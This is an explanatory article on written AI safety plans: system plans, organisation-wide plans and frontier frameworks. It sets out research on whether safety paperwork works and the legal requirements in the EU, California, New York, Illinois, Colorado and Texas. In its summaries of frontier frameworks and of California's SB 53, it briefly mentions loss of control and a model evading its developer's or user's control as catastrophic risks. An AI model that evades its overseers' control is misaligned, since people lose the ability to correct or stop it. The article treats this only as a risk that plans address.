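# Written AI safety plans for organisations: what to put in them and why to write them down

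## What a written AI safety plan is

A written AI safety plan is a document in which an organisation sets out what can go wrong with its artificial intelligence (AI) and what it will do about it. The plan may cover a single tool, such as a program that sorts job applications, or every AI system the organisation runs. The few companies that develop the most capable AI models also publish plans about the models themselves. Plans range from a one-page outline to more than twenty pages.

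Suppose a regional bus company is nine days behind on customer email and buys an AI tool to draft replies, which a clerk checks and sends. The trial goes well. At the last meeting before launch, a clerk asks what happens when the tool gets a refund rule wrong. The manager guesses that whoever sends the email would notice, and someone from IT guesses that the customer would write back. Nobody knows whether the company has to honour a refund it promised by mistake, or who may switch the tool off at the weekend.

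These people are sensible and may well handle the first mistake properly. So far, though, they have only informal practice, which is safety work done by habit, conversation and individual judgement, with no agreed text. Once they write down the clerk's question, the answer they settle on and the name of the person with the off switch, they have the beginnings of a safety plan.

### The basic terms

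The vocabulary of safety planning is older than AI and easier to learn from an example outside it. In *How to deploy AI safely*, Yonatan Zunger says his rules would work equally well for planning a school field trip, so the example here is a teacher taking 30 nine-year-olds to a lake.

A *failure* is when the arrangement goes wrong, such as when a child wanders off while the adults are handing out lunch. A *harm* is the resulting damage to someone, such as when the child falls in. The two need separate words because most children who wander off turn up unhurt, and because the teacher can make wandering either rarer or less dangerous. A *mitigation* is any measure that makes a failure rarer, less damaging or easier to detect and reverse, such as walking in pairs, life jackets or a headcount every twenty minutes. The *residual risk* is what remains with those measures in place, such as the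 chance that a child slips away between headcounts.

The school's *risk tolerance* is the most risk it has decided to accept, stated in advance. It might accept grazed knees but not a child at the water's edge with no adult in reach. A *threshold* is a measured level, fixed in advance, that triggers a stated action. For example, if only four adults turn up, the coach does not leave. A *release condition* is something that must be true before the trip may start, such as having five adults at the gate. For an AI system, it must be true before anyone may start or continue using the system. Organisations often check whether an AI system meets its release conditions through an *evaluation*, a structured test of what the system can do or how it behaves. An *incident* is an event that causes harm, or nearly does, and requires a response under the plan. A child going missing near the water is an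 incident even if the child is found dry at the end of the jetty.

### Zunger's principles

Zunger, Microsoft's deputy chief information security officer for AI, makes the general case for a safety plan in terms that are mostly not specific to AI. He considers a deployment safe, even if something goes wrong, when the team understands as many of the possible failures as it can, has a plan for each that should keep it from growing into a major incident, and is ready to respond to failures nobody foresaw.

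His starting rule is to have a plan for each thing that might go wrong, and he takes "plan" broadly. The team can change the system so that the failure does less damage. It can arrange the larger process so that the failure of one part hardly matters. Or it can make sure that someone will detect the problem and be able to respond. The bus company could stop the tool from stating refund amounts at all. It could have the payments desk check every refund against the ticket, so that a wrong sentence in an email would require little more than an apology. It could also reread a sample of sent emails each week.

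Next, Zunger wants the team to analyse the entire system, including people, for every type of problem. He expects this rule to be the most important, because the fix for a problem in one component is so often in another. He describes an issue that the security team thinks is a privacy problem and the privacy team thinks is a security problem, so neither deals with it. The rule also means the bus company can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't build its tool. The company is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses AI, and it bought the tool from a *developer*, the organisation that built it. Zunger answers that deployers always build their own business processes. The bus company can't alter the model, but it decides how many drafts a clerk must approve in an hour. A clerk who has approved three hundred good drafts by Friday afternoon may stop reading them, and a more accurate tool would,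 if anything, make that worse.

The remaining principle is that the team thinks about failure from the day someone has the idea for the project until the day the system shuts down. The team revises its picture of what could fail whenever the system or the situation changes, as when the bus company gets a new fare table in January.

Zunger puts these three principles into effect through a written safety plan. In it, the team discusses the risks and its plan for each, and briefly describes the system and the problem it is meant to solve. Without that description, he warns, the plan will be illegible to future readers, "including yourself". Someone whose job is to approve systems should read the plan and ask whether it covers everything that might go wrong, including surprises, and whether the proposed solutions make sense.

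He adds that error is intrinsic to how AI works, so a team that needs the right answer every time has probably picked the wrong tool. But he points out that organisations know how to build reliable processes from parts that err, because they have always employed people. He suggests imagining the AI replaced by a room of well-meaning but inexperienced new hires, and asking where a more experienced colleague would want to check their work. This is a good comparison for deciding how far to trust the system, whatever its skill, but it doesn't account for the same error being repeated. Of forty new clerks, some will read a refund rule correctly and others will misread it in several different ways, while one model may misread it the same way in every email it drafts.

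### What the plan should answer

Zunger, who credits written plans with a dramatic fall in errors, wants organisations to expect one for everything. Microsoft has condensed his advice into seven points, given here with the bus company's answers where it would have any:

1. What problem are you trying to solve? Replies take nine days.
2. What is the solution, and could you explain it to the people who will use it? The tool drafts and a clerk sends. Clerks also need to know that the tool has no access to this week's diversions.
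3. What can go wrong? The tool promises a refund that is not due, invents a departure, or puts one customer's address in a reply to another. Clerks stop reading the drafts.
4. What will you do about each of these, and what process will you follow when one of them happens?
5. Draft the plan early, as a bare list if need be, and update it as the solution matures.
6. Take it to colleagues and managers. They may see risks you missed, and they will have agreed on the response before anyone needs it.
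7. If you lead a team, make a template and build it into the way the team works.

Points 1 to 4 go into the document, and the rest are advice on producing it. Point 6 is easy to skip when one person has written a tidy plan alone. At the bus company, this is when staff on the payments desk would learn that the plan depends on them.

### Three forms of plan

The bus company's document is a *system plan*, a safety plan for one AI system or use. The team that builds or runs the system writes it for whoever must approve the launch and for the people who later take over the system. A page or two is often enough.

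An *organisation-wide plan* sets rules for all of an organisation's AI systems. Zunger's reason for having one is that a reviewer who faces many systems needs standard forms, tools and processes. Security, legal or risk staff usually write it, and every team with an AI project has to read it, or at least fill in the form that comes with it. Microsoft's *Empowering our employees with generative AI while keeping the company secure* describes dozens of teams working on AI projects at any given moment. Microsoft fitted its AI rules into procedures those teams already knew, including its standing process for writing secure software and an impact assessment template. The full rules may be long, but an ordinary team might see only the template. A company with one AI tool can do without an organisation-wide plan, but by the fourth or fifth tool it will probably want one, if only to stop each team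 from deciding for itself which risks are acceptable.

A *frontier framework* is the published safety plan of a company that develops the most capable AI models, whatever the company calls it. Senior staff draft it and the company's top leadership approves it. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them. Regulators, outside researchers, rival companies and the company's own employees read these documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is 20 pages long, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 21.

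Much of a frontier framework consists of what the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls if-then commitments. The developer names a capability in advance and states what it will do if a model turns out to have that capability. For example, a developer might commit to tightening its security, restricting access and monitoring use in real time if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use a biological weapon.

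Frontier frameworks address very large harms. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk, for example, includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These frameworks don't cover smaller harms such as a wrongly promised bus refund, so a deployer that buys a model from a company with an excellent framework still needs a plan for its own use of the model. Developers whose models are not yet among the most capable can use *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a fill-in template from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. The template begins with cheap preliminary evaluations.

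Several related documents are easy to confuse with a safety plan. A safety case, as Bengio and colleagues define it, is a step-by-step argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to run in a particular setting. The plan sets out the safety measures, and the safety case has to show that they are enough. A risk register is a running list of risks with the priority, owner and planned mitigation of each, and the failures listed in a system plan can go straight into it. An incident response plan is the procedure for detecting and handling an incident. It can be a chapter of the safety plan or a separate document, as at OpenAI, whose framework refers to it.

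### Frontier frameworks since 2023

METR introduced the idea of a frontier framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind had a framework by the following spring. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more made the same promise later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

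The twelve documents differ more than their titles suggest. METR found that all of them had measures against misuse of deployed models, some form of oversight and a procedure for updates. Nine had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

California law now also requires large developers to publish a framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the law's first year. Partly because of this requirement, some companies now keep two documents. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices meet Californian and European requirements, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) notes that Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework.

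The texts also change quickly, so anyone quoting a frontier framework should give the version or the date. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and, in Williams and Freund's reading, dropped the implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, the ninth version in under three years and the fifth since February. Meta has renamed its framework the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattack capability.

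### Five components

Although plans differ in scale, most share five components: scope, risks, responsibilities, testing and incident response. The table compares the imaginary bus company's plan with OpenAI's framework.

| Component | Bus company's email tool | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Draft replies about refunds and timetables; no letters about injuries | Models that fall under California's frontier law or the EU's rules for models with systemic risk |
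| Risks | Wrong promises, invented departures, leaked addresses, unread drafts | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Responsibilities | The office manager owns the plan; any clerk may switch the tool off | A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on whether the residual risk is acceptable |
| Testing | 200 old emails with known correct answers before launch, then a weekly sample | Evaluations before deployment, with expert testers and outside evaluators to check the findings |
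| Incident response | Whom to call, and how to correct what customers have heard | A separate plan for detecting, investigating and reporting incidents |

Some published checklists leave out some of the five parts. Microsoft's seven points have no item for naming the person who decides or for testing, although Zunger writes about testing at length elsewhere. METR's list of nine common elements has entries for oversight and the timing of tests but not for incident response. A team that uses either list as its template will have to add the missing parts.

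## What a written plan adds to informal practice

The bus company's office manager could remember all five components, and with one tool and four clerks that might work well enough. A written plan takes hours to produce and more hours to keep current, so there should be evidence that it helps. The evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from operating theatres, factories and building sites, where people have been writing safety documents for far longer than they have for AI.

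### What habit does well

Informal practice is quick, and it does not require anyone to foresee a problem or call a meeting. A clerk who notices the email tool quoting last year's fares can tell a colleague at the next desk in ten seconds, and both will then watch for the error.

In *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, a review of safety research, Dekker and Pitzer (2015) point out that procedures don't specify every circumstance in which they fit. Somebody always has to judge whether a procedure suits the situation at hand. The review cites field studies in which experienced operators kept dangerous work under control by adapting procedures, and a few cases in which strict compliance with a procedure led to deaths.

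Safety researchers call the two sides of this gap work-as-imagined and work-as-done, a distinction that HindSight (2017), an air-safety magazine, traces to French ergonomics in the 1950s. The bus company's plan describes a clerk who reads every draft with equal care. After a month, the real clerk has learned that refund replies need reading twice, that timetable replies mostly don't, and that the tool makes mistakes when a customer writes about two journeys at once. Very little of this will get into the plan, partly because the clerk wouldn't think to mention it.

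Knowledge of this kind is easy to lose. Before the 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery, the company had cut several thousand American jobs and outsourced its refining technology work, and many experienced engineers had left. Dekker and Pitzer use the case to argue that organisations should defer to expertise. It also shows the risk of keeping expertise only in people's heads, since those engineers took what they knew with them.

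### Where the two differ

The most obvious advantage of a written plan is that it can preserve checks, and the reasons for them, when staff leave. Suppose a clerk checks an AI tool's refund drafts against the ticket because the tool misread the rule for return tickets during its trial. If she leaves, her replacement will learn to do the same only if somebody remembers to mention it, and may drop the habit in the first busy week without knowing the reason. One line in the plan could preserve both the check and the reason. The company has to keep that line up to date, because if the rule changes, a newcomer will follow the old one with more confidence than if nobody had written it down.

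Writing a plan also exposes disagreement. Everyone at the launch meeting could have agreed to "keep an eye on refunds" while the manager assumed the clerks would do it and IT assumed the customers would. If the draft says "The payments desk checks every refund before the email goes out", the payments desk can reply that it doesn't work on Saturdays. Much of a plan's value may come from drafting it, before anyone reads the finished version.

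Zunger gives a similar explanation for the dramatic fall in errors he reports. In Microsoft's account of his advice, he says people get excited about having clarity in front of them, so they plan more systematically. This is testimony from someone who has spent a career on security and privacy and has presumably seen it happen, but he gives no figures and no comparison with teams that wrote nothing, and he doesn't say which errors he means.

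A written plan also makes it easier for people outside the team to review its practices. In ten minutes, an outsider can read a two-page plan, compare the team's list of failures with their own, and ask why nobody has mentioned customers who write on behalf of a child. Without a written plan, they would have to sit beside the clerks for a fortnight to see what the team does.

A written commitment is most useful when a deadline is close. Suppose the company decides in April that it won't launch if more than two of its 200 test emails contain a false refund promise. In June the count is five, and the posters announcing faster replies have already been printed. If the April decision was only spoken, someone is likely to remember the limit as "a few" and argue that five is within it. If it was written down, someone has to propose raising the limit to five and put their name to the change. They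 may still do so. Frontier developers have also rewritten published commitments, but outsiders could at least compare the old and new versions and see what had been removed.

An auditor or a court will want to know what the company knew, what it decided and when. A dated document is better evidence of this than the recollections of people who now have reasons to remember events in their own favour. The document can also be used against the company, for example if it promises a weekly sample that nobody ever took.

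This last benefit can undermine the others. In *The artefacts of risk management* (2016), Michael Power of the LSE distinguishes documents used at the point of decision, such as a pilot's checklist, from records that let other people judge the decision afterwards. He writes that many studies suggest people in organisations put considerable effort into protecting themselves with a defensible audit trail, and that this may increase the overall risk. A team that writes its plan mainly for people who will judge it later will tend to leave out the failures it doesn't know how to handle, which are the ones colleagues most need to know about.

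The points above rest on argument because nobody appears to have published a controlled study of AI safety plans, comparing similar teams with and without a plan and counting what went wrong. The evidence in older fields is not much better. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, complain that researchers have written about safety cases for more than twenty years with "a near-total absence of evaluation", although almost every safety-critical industry relies on them. There are better data on some simpler documents.

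### The surgical checklist

The most famous of these is the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, a list of 19 items that a surgical team goes through aloud around an operation. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, tested it in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for patients having major operations, introduced the checklist, and recorded outcomes for the next few thousand patients. Deaths fell by more than 40 percent. The Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one-third* (2009) reported an effort to bring the list quickly into most American hospitals.

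A much larger test followed in Ontario, where the health ministry announced that hospitals would have to report publicly how often they used a checklist. They all adopted one between June 2008 and September 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery at each hospital before it adopted the checklist with three months after.

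| | Eight cities, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Before the checklist | 3,733 patients | 109,341 procedures |
| After the checklist | 3,955 patients | 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

The fall in Ontario's death rate was small enough to be chance. The figures are compatible with anything from a reduction of a fifth in the odds of death to a very slight increase, so the checklist may have had a modest benefit, but not one like that of 2009. Among patients admitted to hospital, the death rate fell only from 1.71 percent before the checklist to 1.58 percent after it, so the small overall fall is not explained by Ontario's patients being at too little risk to show an improvement.

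Urbach and colleagues consider several explanations. The 2009 study had no comparison group, and the staff knew that researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful regardless of what was on the list. The other large effects came from hospitals that combined the list with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checklists covering the whole hospital stay. Ontario did not require formal team training, although nearly all its hospitals ran some kind of educational programme.

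Or perhaps the Ontario teams often filled in the form without doing what was on it. Hospitals there reported using the checklist in 92 percent of operations in the first months and at least 98 percent after that. But at one Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory, staff fully completed it for only 39 percent of operations, and the odds of death fell only for those patients. Some of that difference must come from which patients got the full checklist, as Urbach and colleagues say. A team rushing to save a patient's life will probably skip a few items.

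Whichever explanation is right, the reported completion rate was almost useless as evidence of benefit. A bus company that asks clerks to tick "I have read this draft" will also get a figure near 100 percent.

### Having the document and carrying it out

Evidence from California's rules for employers comes closer to separating the effect of writing a plan from the effect of carrying it out. Since 1991 the state has required businesses to have a written injury prevention programme and to carry it out by telling workers about risks, surveying the workplace, removing hazards, training people and investigating injuries. The research institute RAND evaluated the rule using three sets of injury data and inspections up to 2006. Its lead author, John Mendeloff, explained the results to Insurance Journal (2012).

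RAND first found that employers who complied with the specific requirements, such as training workers, had fewer injuries than those who didn't, but that employers who complied with the requirement to have a written programme did not have fewer injuries.

The second test measured injury rates after inspections. In 20 percent of inspections, the inspector cited the employer under the rule only for lacking the document, a citation that carried a $150 fine. Injuries did not fall afterwards. In another 5 percent, the inspector looked further and cited a specific failure to train, find hazards or investigate. Injury rates at those workplaces fell by more than 20 percent over the next two years, or about one injury a year for every hundred employees.

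An employer fined for having no document will presumably get one, so the first group shows roughly what a document does when an outsider demands it and nothing else. The 20 percent in the second group is a little less certain, because inspectors may check a workplace more thoroughly if it has just had a bad year, and an ordinary year often follows a bad one whatever anyone does. Mendeloff called the programme's effects "real, but not very large", and thought the main reason they weren't larger was that inspectors often looked no further than the written document.

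Pennsylvania's safety committee programme had a similar result. According to *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (2010), injury rates fell no faster at firms that joined than at firms that didn't. Injury rates did fall at participating firms that trained their committee members, but so many participants ignored the requirements that the programme as a whole had no detectable effect.

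### Certified safety systems

Results are better when outside auditors check whether a firm does what its documents describe. OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was an international standard for managing health and safety at work. A firm earned a certificate by putting certain processes and procedures in place, regardless of its injury record.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, so a simple comparison would have overstated the benefit of certification. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore matched each certified workplace with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed at each over the same period.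 They estimate that certification cut injuries and illnesses by 20 percent.

Canada has a comparable scheme, the Certificate of Recognition. Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to …*, matched 346 certified Ontario firms with 310 others for the years 2009 to 2020. The rate of injuries that kept people off work fell 28 percent more at the certified firms, while the rate of injuries that required no time off changed by the same amount in both groups. Perhaps certified firms got better at preventing serious injuries. Some may instead have given injured workers light duties rather than sending them home, which would move claims from the first category to the second. The American figures are some evidence against this second explanation, because cases in which a worker had to change or restrict duties also fell, by 24 percent.

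The Ontario benefit was also concentrated in large construction firms and in recent certificates. Macpherson and McLeod found no benefit in small firms or outside construction, and they warn that the construction result may still reflect unmeasured differences between the firms. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) reports a smaller advantage of 12 to 14 percent in western Canada. Injury rates there also varied with certified companies' audit scores.

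These are the most encouraging numbers for a written plan, but certification involves much more than writing. A certified firm also trains people and submits to audits, and its managers have to care enough to pay for all of this. These studies don't show how much the documents contributed. The bus company, which is small and isn't in construction, shouldn't count on a 20 percent improvement from a two-page document about email.

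### The case against writing it down

Critics of safety paperwork think that documents often do nothing and can even make an organisation less safe.

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, describe how this could happen. They call many safety documents "enabling devices", meaning that their practical function is to let work begin. Imagine that the bus company's contract with the county requires a risk assessment before any automated contact with customers. While the assessment is missing, the launch can't go ahead, and somebody may ask what the risks are. The manager downloads a template, changes the company name and files it. The launch can now go ahead, and everyone believes that someone has dealt with the risks, even though they haven't changed.

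Hutchinson and colleagues argue that matters can then get worse. Guesses look more solid in a table, and filling in the form relieves people of the feeling that they ought to do something about the problem. In time the organisation begins to manage the document, checking that it is complete and up to date, instead of the risk it was supposed to describe. The paper is theoretical and has no accident figures, so it can't show how often any of this happens. But the mechanism is believable, and California's inspectors were rewarding the sort of document the paper describes.

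The sociologist Lee Clarke calls the extreme case a "fantasy document", a plan for a disaster that the organisation has little idea how to control. Dekker and Pitzer apply the term to many completed audits, safety cases and probability calculations. They argue that these documents describe a changing system at a single moment, and quickly become obsolete or turn into box-ticking. An AI incident plan can easily become obsolete, for example by telling staff to "roll back to the previous model" after the supplier has withdrawn that model.

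Too much paperwork makes the problem worse. In 2008, two years before the Macondo oil well blew out and killed 11 people, BP warned that it had "too many risk processes" and that they had become too cumbersome to manage. For *Decluttering Safety* (2025), Lim, Lingard and colleagues interviewed 18 people in Australian construction, including contractors, clients, regulators and union officials, and heard the same complaint. A union representative described 32-page instructions for doing a job safely and admitted to forgetting them after the first few pages. An employers' representative said that because nobody read the longest instructions, workers now had to fill in an extra card about the same hazards. One company kept using a form to track its drivers after installing equipment that showed where every vehicle was. The interviews were about useless paperwork, so they would naturally turn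 up examples, and Lim and colleagues caution that nobody has tested what happens when a firm removes such paperwork.

Dekker and Pitzer also cite a finding that written safety policies, record-keeping and emergency response planning are among the measures with the lowest returns. The finding comes from *Construction Safety Risk Mitigation* (Hallowell and Gambatese, 2009), and it is weaker than it sounds. The ranking is informed opinion about building sites, gathered from a panel of experts over several rounds using the Delphi method, and is not based on injury counts. The policies that ranked low were general statements that the company takes safety seriously. Job hazard analysis, which identifies what could go wrong in a particular task, ranked about halfway, and it is much closer to a system plan than a policy statement is. The top-ranked measures included support from senior management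 and employee involvement, neither of which a team can produce by writing.

In the most serious example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, a judge who had led the official review of the accident, explained in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe and caused the fire.

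The Nimrod had a safety case, finished the year before the crash, but it missed the danger. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review passages in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The people who produced it assumed that an aircraft that had flown for thirty years was "safe anyway", so they treated the work as paperwork to complete. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* quotes the review as calling the result "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

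Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave as saying that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk, and that the aircraft would not have been lost. So the Nimrod accident is evidence for careful written analysis as well as against careless analysis. Rae and colleagues would add that a single accident is poor evidence for either conclusion, because accidents are rare and by definition have unusual outcomes. Nobody knows how many mediocre safety cases were never followed by an accident, or how many good ones prevented a fire.

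### When writing helps

Taken together, the studies suggest that a document helps if it leads people to do something they otherwise wouldn't, and if somebody checks that they do it. The weekly sample of sent emails belongs in the bus company's plan only if the plan also names who reads it and the manager occasionally asks what they found. A small organisation that can keep up only four measures will usually do better to plan those four than to list fifteen.

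How much a written plan adds depends on what its writers think it is for. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recalls a remark by Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk". The team behind the Nimrod safety case had reached its conclusion before it began. A reviewer can test for this by asking what changed because of the plan. If writing it did not alter the design, add a check, delay anything or at least start an argument, the plan probably describes a decision that had already been made.

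The text also needs to be near the decision it concerns, as Power's checklists are. Dekker and Pitzer have doubts about paperwork, but they accept that surgical checklists have worked in many places. They suggest that one reason is that teams use them in an "island" of relative calm before the operation starts. Organisations that use AI have similar moments, such as the meeting that approves a launch or the hour before a new model version goes live. On a Friday afternoon with three hundred drafts waiting, there is no such calm, and the company would do better to limit the number of drafts than to write a longer instruction about reading them.

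The people who do the work should help to write the plan, since they know where the work differs from how planners imagine it. They should also keep some freedom to depart from the plan. For example, a one-line rule that any clerk may switch off the email tool works because it doesn't limit them to a list of reasons. A clerk who has a bad feeling about the tool's drafts can switch it off at once and explain later. If the worry proves right, the explanation can go into the next version of the plan.

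## What laws and standards require in writing

No AI law requires the bus company to write a safety plan for its email tool, and the same is true for most organisations that use AI for ordinary office work. Whether an organisation must write one depends on what its AI does, where it operates and whether it built the model. If the bus company ran routes in Belgium and bought a tool to rank applicants for driving jobs, EU law would class that tool as high-risk and require its supplier to have a written risk management system. California already requires the companies that train the most capable models to publish a safety plan and follow it.

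### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lists the uses of AI it treats as high-risk. They include hiring and managing staff, deciding who gets credit, pricing life and health insurance, marking exams and assessing claims for public benefits. AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts also counts as high-risk. The duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028.

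The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must do most of the writing. Article 9 requires a documented risk management system that covers the product's whole life. The developer must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must also adopt measures against those risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must test the AI system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, set out in written policies, procedures and instructions. These cover thirteen subjects, including testing, data management, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers and staff. A small firm may do all this on a smaller scale, provided it gives people the same level of protection.

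A company can become a provider without training a model. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially changes one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. If a manager at the bus company began pasting job applications into the email tool and asking for a shortlist, it would be unclear whether the company had taken on those duties, and it would need to ask its lawyers.

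Other deployers have less to write. They must follow the supplier's instructions, give oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Some must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. This duty applies to public bodies, to private companies that use high-risk systems in providing public services, and to anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or price life or health insurance. Article 27 asks them to describe:

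- the process in which they will use the system
- how long and how often they will use it
- the groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what they will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

This is close to a system plan, so a bank that has written a good plan for its loan assistant will already have most of the material. But the list leaves out test results and release conditions, so a bank that completes only the assessment still needs to document those.

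An organisation that thinks it has until December 2027 may already need a written impact assessment under European data protection law. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation has required one whenever an organisation's use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people, particularly if the technology is new. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and the measures against them.

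### Colorado and Texas

American states have mostly asked less of ordinary deployers. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have made many of them keep a risk management programme and complete impact assessments, but the state replaced it before those duties took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it relies mainly on notices to the people affected. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports the privacy group's complaint that the change removes "many important safety and testing requirements". From 1 January 2027, companies that use automated systems in important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, must tell those people about the systems and explain decisions that go against them. A company will need written procedures to do this reliably, but it will not need a full plan to satisfy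 the state.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, does not require a safety plan but gives companies reasons to write one. It bans certain intentional abuses, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company can't cure. A company has a defence if it can show that it found the violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with a recognised risk management framework, such as the one the Act names from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The state's attorney general may also demand a description of a system's purpose, known limitations, performance measures and safeguards, which a company can draw from an up-to-date plan.

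### Frontier developers in three American states

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies its main duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that operations used in later fine-tuning count towards the threshold. A company that only buys access to such a model has no duties under the law.

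SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The developer's frontier framework must describe how it:

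- takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice
- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses whether a model has reached them
- applies mitigations, and reviews whether they are adequate before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
- uses outside assessors
- protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
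- makes sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
- manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models
- decides when to update the framework

The developer must publish the framework on its website and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It may redact trade secrets and details that would weaken security if published, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why. Before it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk and describes the role of outside evaluators.

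SB 53 also requires the developer to comply with its own framework. If a company promises two rounds of outside testing and carries out one, it has broken the law, even though the statute itself doesn't require two rounds. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That is a small sum for a company with revenue in the billions, and having to argue in court about its own published words is probably the stronger deterrent.

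New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in spring 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought it close to California's law. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Guides written before the amendments list much higher penalties and a different test for who is covered, so a compliance team should check the date of any summary it uses.

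Illinois enacted a third law, SB 315, in mid-2026. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three laws share nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms. The main difference is that Illinois requires large developers to have an independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that these developers must keep an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and give officers and directors quarterly summaries.

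Legislators in New York and California tried to require outside checks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, says New York's bill originally required developers to use third-party evaluators, but this requirement was removed after fierce opposition. A similar requirement was added to California's bill in July 2025 and removed before the final text. Developers in both states need only disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

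### Frontier developers in the European Union

The AI Act applies to more models than California's law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and the European Commission can designate smaller models too. The Act has no revenue test. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them, document attempts to make them misbehave, mitigate systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then.

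The Act itself doesn't tell developers to write a framework. That duty comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document of July 2025 that sets out one way of meeting the Act's requirements. A company that signs the code's Safety and Security chapter promises to write a Safety and Security Framework. In it, the company must:

- define tiers of risk, explain which level it accepts, and say what mitigations each tier calls for
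- estimate when its models will reach a tier they have not reached yet
- set trigger points for lighter evaluations between the full ones
- allocate responsibility for each systemic risk
- explain how it will update the framework

Signatories reassess the framework at least every twelve months and give the Commission a largely unredacted copy. The public may see only a summary. A developer that doesn't sign, such as Meta, has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

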